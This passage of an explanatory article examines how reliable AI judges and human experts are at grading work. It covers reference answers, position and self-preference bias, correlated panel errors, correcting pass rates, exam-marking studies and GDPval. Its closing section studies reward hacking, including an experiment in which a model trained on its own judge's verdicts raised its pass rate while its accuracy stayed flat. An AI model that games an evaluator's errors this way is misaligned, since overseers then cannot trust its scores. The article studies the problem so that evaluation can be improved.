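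Agreement with the experts is reported as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. If two graders agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

The table, from the April 2026 version of the paper, gives kappa for single ratings, with separate values for questions the judge itself had answered correctly and those it had got wrong.

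| Judge | Judge knew the answer, no reference | Judge knew the answer, expert reference | Judge got it wrong, no reference | Judge got it wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

On questions that the judges had got wrong, their verdicts without a reference were little better than chance. With a reference, every judge's agreement with the experts on these questions was at least 0.56, and GPT-4o's was higher than on the questions it could answer. So the judges did badly without a reference because they didn't know the answer, rather than because the questions were harder to grade. A model that thinks the lease expense is $3,000 is likely to accept other answers of $3,000, and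 may well reject the correct answer of $7,875.

Asking the judge to write its own reference first doesn't solve this. In pairwise comparisons on questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its kappa was 0.30 without a reference and 0.16 with its own answer as the reference, although the error margins overlap. With an expert's answer as the reference, it was 0.83.

The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared references on the questions that GPT-4o could answer, pooling all five judges. Kappa was 0.69 with expert answers and 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed were right. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with answers that people had edited to make them wrong. So a subtly wrong reference can be worse than none, and such references occur in practice. The researchers checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for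 their MT-Bench questions and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

These judges are old. Newer models could answer many more of the finance questions, so they should also judge answers to more of them well. The difficulty probably moves to harder questions, which are the ones an evaluator needs to test a new model.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran similar tests in three languages. Without a reference, their judges accepted too many wrong answers, giving a high false-positive rate *F*. Adding the reference reversed up to 85% of verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgements. The 85% is the largest effect they saw, so it doesn't represent a typical error rate.

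### What the judge needs to see

A source document is sometimes more useful to a judge than a reference answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't give enough information to tell. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the same judge was also given the passages, it identified a price of $100 to $300 per square foot in one of them.

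Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho measured how much difference such material makes. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge the answers to 500 questions, each with one correct and one made-up answer. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. In the earlier notation, this is (*T* + 1 − *F*)/2, so discrimination, *T* − *F*, is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. The table gives *T* and *F*, calculated from the published rates.

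| Shown with the question and answer | Balanced accuracy | T | F | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0.919 | 96% | 12% | 0.84 |
| Source knowledge | 0.852 | 85% | 15% | 0.70 |
| Neither | 0.645 | 46% | 17% | 0.29 |

Some of the reference's advantage arises because correct answers here repeat the reference, which makes them easy to accept. But the judge also rejected slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference than with the source.

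Without either, this judge was too strict and rejected more than half of the correct answers, whereas Kranti and Vajjala's were too lenient. Its instructions listed kinds of error to look for, which may have made it stricter. It did better by 0.145 when Kumar and colleagues showed it only the answer, without the question. They suggest that the question led the judge to form its own answer and mark others against it. If so, its own answer served as a reference, and was often wrong. However, the two prompts also differed in wording.

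A reference can make a judge less accurate when a task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues had the judge look for false sentences in summaries of news articles. Given the article, the judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.769. Adding a correct human-written summary as a reference lowered this to 0.618 and raised the share of true sentences flagged as false from 31% to 70%. With only the reference summary, the judge scored 0.552, about the same as with neither text (0.565). Two good summaries of one article can include different facts, and the judge seems to have treated any fact missing from the reference as an error.

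A more expensive judge didn't make up for a missing document. On 1,100 claims about documents, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 or more scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

Before running their experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 predictions, counting each separately testable part as one. They tested 81, and only 32 met the standard they had set, although 50 went in the predicted direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders can't yet confirm the dates. The results on the 500 questions were exploratory, but the researchers repeated that experiment twice and got nearly the same scores. They did predict that the reference would harm the judging of summaries, though they had already seen some of the related results. That finding comes from one set of articles and one judge.

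### When the reference contradicts the judge

A judge doesn't always follow the reference it receives. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones. For one question about a goalkeeper, they changed the reference from "Gianluigi Buffon" to "Joyce John II", who isn't a footballer. They showed thirteen judges answers that matched either the old reference or the new one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept "Joyce John II" and reject "Gianluigi Buffon".

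GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random replacements on science questions. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost less than three points on every set of questions. A Qwen model lost 49 points, but a version of it trained to reason at length lost only 14. Larger models were not consistently better. The judges' main mistake was to reject answers that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge would have given, so the judges could evidently compare an answer with a reference.

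Changing the prompt only partly helped GPT-4o. Stronger instructions to follow the reference reduced its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66 points, but reduced the loss when the replacements were plausible.

Whether a judge is wrong to ignore the reference depends on which of the two is correct. If the key gave π/2 for the integral that ends in x/15, a judge that worked out the integral and overruled the key would be correct, and Krumdick and colleagues saw a few judges overrule wrong references in this way. But evaluators often supply a reference because they don't trust the judge's knowledge, and when a judge overrules it, they are relying on that knowledge again. A disagreement between the judge and the reference is a good reason for a person to look at the question.

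### Position, length and a model's own text

Judges can favour whichever answer comes first in a pairwise comparison. A judge that always chose the first answer would give a system a perfect score if that system's answers always came first. Krumdick and colleagues therefore showed each pair in both orders and counted a tie if the judge chose a different answer when the order changed. Many evaluators avoid the problem by rating each answer in a separate prompt. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* uses this method.

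Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, so a system can raise its score with sentences that add no information. Separate prompts don't remove this preference.

Models often favour text they wrote themselves, possibly because it is familiar to them. Krumdick and colleagues found that, on average, judges accepted more wrong answers when grading their own work than when grading other models'. The gap was especially large when the judges had no reference or used their own answer as one, and an expert's reference reduced it.

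More recent judges still show large biases, which don't always favour the system being graded. Rao and Callison-Burch had current models rate essays by people learning English. Human raters put 36% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, but the three language models and Jev, a specialised judge, each put at most about 4% there. The researchers suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Ratings can also change when repeated. In a small check, GPT-5.6 Luna gave the same verdict twice on 71 of 82 items.

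### Do explanations help a rater?

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the explanation that usually comes with a system's answer helps a rater spot mistakes. The raters were 19 undergraduates who had passed a mathematics test. The study used 40 competition problems with answers from language models, and half of the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without an explanation and eight with one.

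The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. A difference this small could easily be chance with about 150 judgements in each condition, but the explanations clearly didn't help much. The students could work out many of the problems for themselves.

Three model raters seemed to benefit far more from explanations, which raised their accuracy from 55% to 85% when they had to answer immediately. Part of this gain arose because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many problems that such raters had misjudged without an explanation. When the models could reason briefly before answering, explanations raised their accuracy from 85% to 91%, so explanations may help mostly by supplying reasoning that the rater hasn't done.

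Zhu and colleagues also used model raters to compare explanations from different systems. They sorted answers into four groups by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without the explanation. They then averaged the rater's accuracy with the explanation across the four groups, so a rater that accepted every answer would score 0.5 however accurate the system was. The most accurate systems tended to have some of the lowest scores, mainly because their wrong answers were harder to recognise.

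Training a model on people's preferences had a similar effect in one case. On a set of school arithmetic problems, raters given explanations from an early version of the open model Tulu 3.1 caught 72% of the wrong answers that a rater had accepted without an explanation. When the explanations came from the model after preference training, they caught 60%. Rewriting explanations in a different style or adding statements of confidence didn't help raters, but adding information from elsewhere did, such as a comparison with other attempts at the same problem or the results of a fact check.

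### Why a panel helps less than expected

If one judge is unreliable, an evaluator might ask nine and take the majority verdict. Suppose each judge is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right 98% of the time. But if all nine always make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

Real panels fall between these cases. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. A panel of k judges then carries as much information as this number of independent ones:

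n = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of ρ = 0.391 in a panel of nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to n = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because n approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6, as the number of judges grows.

All nine judges on the panel were right on 290 of 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one item. A unanimous verdict from nine independent judges is almost certainly right, but up to 15% of this panel's unanimous verdicts could be wrong.

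Choosing different kinds of judge helps only somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation, 0.206, among ten judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Judges from the same model family shared more errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but varying the family or prompt style did not eliminate shared errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch tested Jev, a judge that returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They took 84 ratings in which Jev was wrong but most confident and compared them with three ordinary language models' ratings of the same items. Of those models' 252 ratings, 96% repeated Jev's error, compared with about 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Some of these may not have been errors, because people had often disagreed about the same items. Still, no panel in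 the study did significantly better than its best single judge. Sending only Jev's less confident verdicts to a second judge saved money but improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

Panels can be useful. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which several small judges from different families matched human ratings better than one large judge. But an evaluator who wants to rely on a panel's agreement should first measure how often its members are wrong together, which again requires some correct labels.

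### Correcting the pass rate

An evaluator can keep the same judge, measure how often it errs, and correct for those errors with the earlier formula, a = (p − F)/(T − F). *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives figures for a model judge that graded GPT-4o's answers to questions about regulations. Two of the researchers also graded answers, using the official answers and the legal documents.

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
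|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge passed 61.2% + 0.9% = 62.1% of the answers, but people accepted 72.0%. *T* is 61.2/72.0, or 0.85, and *F* is 0.9/28.0, or about 0.032. The formula gives

a = (0.621 − 0.032)/(0.85 − 0.032) = 0.72

This has to match the human figure, because *T* and *F* came from the same answers. The formula is useful for new answers that nobody has labelled. If the judge passed 70% of GPT-4o's answers to another 10,000 questions of the same kind, the estimate would be (0.70 − 0.032)/0.818, or about 82%.

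As the example of the persuasive system showed, reusing *T* and *F* for another system can give a badly wrong estimate. If a new system has the same *T* but a false-positive rate of F′, the formula gives

estimate = a + (1 − a)(F′ − F)/(T − F)

The second term is the error. If the new system is 60% accurate and *F*′ is 0.20, the estimate is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.168/0.818, or about 68%. The error is larger for less accurate systems and for judges with less discrimination. With Kumar and colleagues' judge, a 10-point rise in *F* would raise this system's estimate by about 5 points if the judge had a reference, and by about 14 points if it had neither a reference nor a source.

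*F* probably differs between models. Krumdick and colleagues found that it was higher when judges graded their own answers, and Zhu and colleagues found that wrong answers from more accurate systems were harder to catch. A company that measures *F* on last year's model and applies it to this year's may therefore overstate its progress.

*F* also varies between questions. Shen and colleagues group answers by how confident the judge is, estimate *T* and *F* separately in each group, and combine the results. They also use the human labels to limit *T* and *F* to a plausible range. In their tests, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, and the gains were largest when labels were scarce. It still needs human labels for the system being evaluated.

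Labels of wrong answers are especially scarce for a good system. If people label 50 answers from a system that is 90% accurate, only about five will be wrong. A judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers has a 17% chance of rejecting all five, and the evaluator would then estimate *F* as zero. With *T* = 0.9, the judge passes 84% of the system's answers, so the corrected accuracy would be 0.84/0.9, or 93.3%. This would put the share of wrong answers at 6.7% instead of 10%, which is a third too low.

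The argument about the driving charge has no such labels until somebody chooses a standard, and the pass rate alone doesn't show how many answers are correct. An 80% pass rate could come from a perfect system if the judge accepts 80% of correct answers, or from a system that is always wrong if the judge accepts 80% of wrong ones. The evaluator can ask people to label some of the answers, but *T* and *F* will then measure the judge's agreement with those people, who may miss the same errors as the judge.

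## How well do human experts judge reasoning they cannot check?

Evaluators who measure how often a model judge is wrong usually treat experts' marks as correct, but experts can disagree widely about the same piece of work. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, describe an exam answer that three Thai bar examiners marked 1, 7 and 8 out of 10.

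The question was about when a director's dealings with outsiders bind a company. The candidate reached the right conclusions and discussed whether the outsiders had acted in good faith, but didn't cite the section of the code that protects outsiders who do. Under the Bar Council's marking rules, a right answer with unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1 and a right answer with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. The rules don't cover a right answer that leaves out the decisive section. One examiner thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, and the other two thought the rest of the argument largely made up for it.

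Three model judges marked the same answer, using the question, marking rules and official answer that the examiners also had. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave it 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 6. All three noticed the missing section. The examiners' marks averaged 5.3, though none was close to that, so an evaluator who compared the models with the average would conclude that they had marked almost perfectly.

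The examiners and models marked 15 answers, five to each of three questions. Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three models. The difference came from the question about directors, where the examiners' alpha was −0.34. On the other ten answers, both groups had an alpha of 0.75. These figures are imprecise because there were so few answers, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' overall alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

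The models' higher agreement doesn't show that their marks were better. Graders who all gave one point per page would agree perfectly, but their marks would be worthless. Claude 4.6 Opus gave the same marks each time the researchers reran it, so it applies some standard consistently, but that standard may not be a good one. The three models still had an alpha of 0.47 when the researchers withheld the official answer, so they must mark in some similar ways that don't depend on that answer.

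The researchers then tried 26 models, including these three. On the three answers that divided the examiners most, 22 models gave average marks close to those of the two lenient examiners. Three models' averages fell in between, and one model came close to the strict examiner but gave 5.5 to one of the answers. An evaluator who picks the model that agrees best with a panel will therefore tend to pick one that follows the majority. Here the majority was two of the three examiners, and Akarajaradwong and colleagues consider both readings of the rules legitimate.

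They also recall a much larger experiment from 2014, in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

### An exam with errors that anyone could look up

In the Thai exam, nobody could show that either reading was wrong. A Polish exam gives a clearer test of a model judge because some of the mistakes were factual. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates have two hours to write a judgment on a set of facts. To pass, they need at least 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors.

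The official examining committee marked the three judgments. GPT-4o then marked them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

| Author of the judgment | Use of law, committee (of 30) | Use of law, GPT-4o (of 30) | Total, committee | Total, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 28 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 28 | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 | 28 | 8 | 85 |

The committee failed all three, while GPT-4o would have passed them all with high marks. GPT-4o's totals were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's differed by up to 29. For language and style, which carry 10 points, the committee gave 7 each to GPT-4.1 and Claude, and GPT-4o gave them 8 each, so the committee and GPT-4o disagreed mostly about substance.

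The committee's marks are judgements too, and its members may have been stricter if they knew that models had written the texts. But the judgment Claude wrote cited articles that don't exist, which anyone with a copy of the law can confirm, and GPT-4o gave it 28 out of 30 for its use of the law. The study used only three texts and one judge model, which is now old, so it can't show how common such failures are. It does show that a model can miss errors of this kind even when given a correct analysis.

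### Rating research ideas before and after the experiments

Another way to test experts is to have someone carry out a plan after they have judged it. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) did this with research ideas about language models.

They took the ideas from their own earlier study, in which 49 researchers wrote ideas and 79 reviewers rated them alongside a model's ideas, without knowing which were which. The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as part of a larger system. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the system generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than the researchers'.

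For the later study, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea on a topic the researcher had chosen. Nineteen of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the model. Each researcher ran the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which took an average of 103 hours. Then 58 reviewers, who again didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code. The table gives the 43 ideas' average scores out of 10, before and after the experiments.

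| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas were ahead on every measure before the experiments and behind on every measure afterwards. Their lower final scores could be due to chance, since there were only 43 projects. The difference in how far the scores fell is much less likely to be due to chance, because it was statistically significant on all four measures.

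An idea that reviewers liked on paper was about as likely to do badly as one they hadn't liked, even though the average scores for human ideas hardly changed on three measures. For human ideas, the correlation between expected and final scores was 0.02 for effectiveness and 0.16 for the overall score. For the model's ideas, these correlations were 0.17 and −0.09.

These correlations are uncertain, partly because the samples are small. Reviewers also disagree with each other, which lowers a correlation even if the quality of the ideas stays the same. If noise from this disagreement made up half of the variation in each set of scores, the correlation could be at most about 0.5.

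#### What changed between the two ratings

The people running the experiments could change details but not the proposed method. They made about three changes per idea in both groups, such as using newer models or different datasets. In six of the model's ideas, they replaced the proposed human evaluation with an automatic one to save time and money. One of these ideas had excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages were going to rate the results. A later reviewer criticised the finished project for having no human evaluation.

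Leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusions, but it does suggest that the ideas did well at first partly because a model can propose an expensive study without having to run it. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise summarises early studies as finding that models' ideas seemed novel but were often less feasible than people's.

The reviewers also had more information the second time. Before the experiments, some wrote that an idea would be exciting if it worked, and scored it on that assumption. Afterwards, reviewers could see whether it had worked. They also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable measures of success and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

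#### How far the second rating can be trusted

The second rating is still a judgement, made by different reviewers who read a paper instead of a proposal. Reviewers may expect more of a paper, which could explain why overall scores fell for both groups. But this wouldn't by itself explain why the scores of the model's ideas fell three times as far.

The effectiveness scores come closest to comparing reviewers' judgements with ground truth, because the first group had to guess whether a method would beat existing ones and the second group could read the results. On the second group's review form, a 6 means noticeable improvements in some settings, a 5 means mixed results and a 3 means the method is mostly on par with existing ones. The model's ideas fell from 6.0, a modest expected success, to 4.1, which indicates little or no success.

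The model's ideas lost a full point for novelty, which is harder to interpret because running an experiment doesn't change how much an idea differs from earlier work. Newer publications probably don't explain the drop, since the human ideas were just as old and lost almost nothing. The second group may have understood the methods better after seeing them in use. Disappointing results may also have lowered their opinion of the rest of a project, in which case part of the drop is a bias in the second rating.

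A good idea can also fail because someone carries it out badly. Reviewers thought the two groups of projects followed the original ideas about equally closely and had code of equal quality, but people spent longer on the human ideas, 113 hours on average compared with 94. All the ideas were about prompting language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date. The study is therefore better evidence about reviewing proposals than about how well today's models do research or how well AI systems can run whole projects.

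### What polished writing used to show

The Polish committee and the reviewers of research ideas were both more impressed at first than they were later. Karp and colleagues report that even the committee initially thought the models' judgments looked legally valid, because they had the right form and refined language, but its members found the faults when they read more closely.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, offers an explanation in Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*. He says a terrible mathematician used to be a terrible mathematical writer too, and would emphasise the wrong things. "But AI has broken that signal," he says, adding that AI systems are much better at sounding right than at being right.

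Good writing used to be a useful sign that a proof was correct, because people learned to write convincing proofs in much the same way as they learned to find correct ones, through years of reading, attempting and correcting them. Someone who hadn't done this work would show it by belabouring a trivial step or skipping the difficult one. A language model can learn the style of a good proof from millions of examples and reproduce it whether or not the argument is correct. Training models on people's approval may make this problem worse.

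Suppose half of the manuscripts a journal receives are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones are well written. Out of 100 manuscripts, 45 sound and 10 unsound ones are well written, so a well-written manuscript has an 82% chance of being sound. If AI tools raise the share of unsound manuscripts that are well written to 90%, this chance falls to 50%, the same as for any other manuscript. The quality of the writing then no longer helps an editor judge whether a manuscript is sound, even though well-written papers look the same as before.

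These numbers are invented, and the signal has probably not disappeared entirely. It was never perfect, though. Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to great applause in 1993, but a reviewer later found a serious flaw that took Wiles another year to fix.

The loss of the signal also affects how reviewers divide their time. In *AI in math* (Vels, 2026), the mathematician Jim Portegies explains that reviewers used to rely more on authors to make sure their papers were correct, and could concentrate on whether the results were interesting. He says that more manuscripts now involve AI and would need a much more thorough check, and that it is not yet clear whether reviewers will do it. Tao and other mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, under which researchers should disclose how they use AI and a person must remain responsible for the result. This could restore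 some of authors' old incentive to check their work, but only if those authors can understand what the model wrote.

Tao thinks mathematicians can avoid most of the problem by having models write proofs that software such as Lean can check. Lawyers and accountants have no equivalent way to check a whole piece of work.

### Comparing professional work in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest attempts to have professionals grade such work. It includes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, finance and journalism. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours and might require a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a legal document.

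For 220 of the tasks, professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's. They saw the request, the supporting files and the two unlabelled pieces of work, and chose the better piece or declared a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three people graded each attempt.

In the results from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as better than or as good as the human expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. It was especially strong on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. The ranking of the two models therefore depends partly on how much weight graders give to appearance, and a client who cares only about the figures might reverse it.

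The labels were hidden, but graders may still have guessed who wrote what. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader with strong views about AI could have let these clues affect their grades.

In GDPval, two graders who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie as half agreement with a win or a loss. If we ignore ties and assume that one choice is always right, the calculation used for the Open Proof Corpus gives each grader an 82% chance of choosing correctly, compared with about 95% for the people who graded proofs. But some of the disagreement in GDPval is probably a matter of taste, since two editors can prefer different drafts of an article without either being wrong.

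OpenAI also built an automated grader, based on GPT-5, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time. The researchers describe this as only 5 points below the agreement between people. Under the same assumptions, though, the grader would make the right choice about 75% of the time, 7 points below a person. It agreed with people less often about the work of OpenAI's stronger models, which may be because it favours text like its own. The researchers still recommend human graders.

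To see how serious GPT-5's failures were, the researchers asked other professionals to rate work that the original grader had judged worse than the human version. In 23% of the ratings, they judged GPT-5's work to be better. They rated it bad or catastrophic in about 29%, including roughly 3% catastrophic, and acceptable but weaker in most of the rest. To side with GPT-5, a rater had to choose an option that explicitly disagreed with the original grader. Some may have been reluctant to do this, so the 23% could understate the disagreement.

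As with any pairwise comparison, a win in GDPval doesn't show that the work is correct. Both versions of a tax calculation could contain the same mistake, and the better-presented one would win.

### When expert judgement is the only standard

Someone could object that these comparisons measure experts against a standard that doesn't exist. In fields where experts' decisions settle the answer, saying that they were mistaken may mean only that other experts would have decided differently. The Thai candidate's mark is whatever the authorised examiners decide. Neither of the two readings is wrong now, though one would become wrong if the Bar Council added a rule about omitted sections. Similarly, a court's interpretation of a contract settles what the contract requires, at least until a higher court disagrees.

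This is right about the Thai exam, and evaluators should account for it. Akarajaradwong and colleagues suggest comparing model judges with each legitimate reading rather than with an average. An evaluator who kept all three marks would see that a model's 5.5 matches neither reading. Similarly, reporting that seven economists found the argument about the driving charge convincing and five didn't is more informative than reporting a score of 58%.

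But the objection doesn't make every expert verdict equally good. A legal judgment that cites a nonexistent article is faulty however many experts approve it. Even where nobody can look up the answer, experts distinguish their first impressions from their considered views. The Polish committee thought its initial impression had been wrong, not that it was an alternative reading of the law. If the standard is what experts would conclude after careful study, an expert with ten minutes and no documents can fall short of it.

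### Making expert judgement more reliable

Reviewers rarely have enough time to study work carefully. In the research-idea study, they spent an average of 53 minutes on each project, which had taken someone else about 100 hours. In GDPval, professionals took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work that would have taken 404 minutes to produce.

Patwardhan and colleagues show that checking and redoing a model's work can take up most of the time the model saves. GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than a professional. If the professional reviews each result and redoes the whole task whenever GPT-5's version is worse than the human one, which was 61% of the time, the review takes 109 minutes and redoing the work adds an expected 246 minutes (0.61 × the 404 minutes needed to do the task by hand). With GPT-5's own few minutes, the total is about 360 minutes, only 1.12 times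 faster than doing everything by hand. The professional could save more time by reading less carefully, but would then miss more errors. The calculation doesn't include the harm from a serious mistake that gets through.

Extra time helps most when experts also have the material they need. A reviewer could study a research proposal all day without finding out whether the method works. One of the model's proposals relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and the person running the experiments had to remove it. A reviewer could have discovered this beforehand by searching for the dataset. Reviewers of legal work need to open every statute and case the text cites, because a false citation can look exactly like a real one.

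Using several graders also helps, but as with panels of model judges, it helps less when they make the same errors. If GDPval's graders made their errors independently, a majority of three would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 82% for one. Graders should therefore not see each other's verdicts (the examiners in the Thai study marked separately), but polished writing could still mislead all of them.

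Training graders together can raise their agreement further without improving their marks. If the Thai examiners had met beforehand and adopted the strict reading, their alpha would have been higher, but the data would not have shown the lenient reading. Akarajaradwong and colleagues chose not to hold such a meeting because they wanted to see how the examiners differed. A meeting makes more sense when the organisers have a reason to prefer one reading, which they can then write into the rules.

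Experts can also learn from how their past judgements turned out. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, but someone who reviews research proposals may never hear what became of the ones they rejected. Si and colleagues propose using the results of experiments to improve the ideas that models generate, and reviewers could be shown the same results. They didn't test whether this would improve the reviewers' predictions.

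The reviewers overestimated the effectiveness of the model's ideas by 1.9 points on average. They could correct for this by lowering every score by that amount, but the ideas would stay in the same order, so the reviewers would be no better at choosing which one to pursue. To choose better, they would have to go back to individual proposals, such as the one with the nonexistent dataset, and work out what they could have noticed at the time.

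## What happens when a model is trained or selected to satisfy the judge?

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers use its verdicts to improve a model. They might train the model to give answers that the judge accepts, or have it write many answers and keep the one the judge rates highest. Both methods favour answers the judge accepts, including wrong ones.

In the question about the lease, the right expense is $7,875 and the tempting wrong answer is $3,000. Suppose a model answers $7,875 in 20% of its attempts, $3,000 in another 20%, and $10,500 (the expense for a full year) in the other 60%. A judge accepts the first two answers and rejects the third. Training on the judge's verdicts will make $10,500 rare, and the pass rate will rise from 40% towards 100%. But the judge rewards $7,875 and $3,000 equally, so accuracy could end up anywhere between 0% and 100%. If the judge accepted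 only $3,000, training would eliminate the right answer.

A model trained or selected to satisfy a judge can get a higher score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing the task better. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that some errors are harmless. If a judge gives every answer one point too many, the best answer still gets the highest score. Errors are harmful when they give a wrong answer at least as high a score as a right one and the model can find that wrong answer.

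### How far the pass rate can exceed accuracy

Subtracting the accuracy *a* from the pass rate, p = aT + (1 − a)F, gives the gap between the two:

p − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts right answers that it rejects. The gap is largest, at 1 − *a*, when the judge accepts everything (*F* = *T* = 1).

Because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, a judge can overrate a system that is 95% accurate by at most 5 points, but one that is 20% accurate by up to 80. The possible error is therefore largest on tasks that a model usually gets wrong, which are often the tasks where developers most want it to improve.

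### Training a model on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how close a model can get to this limit. The main experiment used Qwen3-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. Zhou paired answers the judge had accepted with ones it had rejected, and trained the model to make the accepted ones more likely. A program checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate test questions against the answer key. Neither the judge nor the training process had access to these results.

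Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's reasoning mode and having it return only a final answer and brief working in a fixed format. This left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

Before training, the model was right 20.9% of the time. The judge accepted 96.4% of its right answers and 65.1% of its wrong ones, so the pass rate was

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 = 0.716

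After training, the pass rate was 93.8% and accuracy was 20.2%, averaged over three runs. The gap between them had grown from 51 points to 74, close to the limit of 79. Most of the gap existed before training because the judge was already poor. Training removed most of the information in the judge's verdicts. The share of accepted answers that were right fell from 28% to about 21%, almost the same as the share for all answers.

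The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average than before, so judges' tendency to favour long answers doesn't explain this result. These answers were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the key and kept the data and training method the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap changed by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from using the judge's verdicts as the reward, not from the training method.

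#### Other judges accept the same mistakes

The model might have learned to exploit a quirk of one judge. To test this, Zhou gave the answers from before and after training to other judges not used in training. The panel in the last row accepts an answer only if the first three judges all accept it.

| Judge | F before | F after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
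| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
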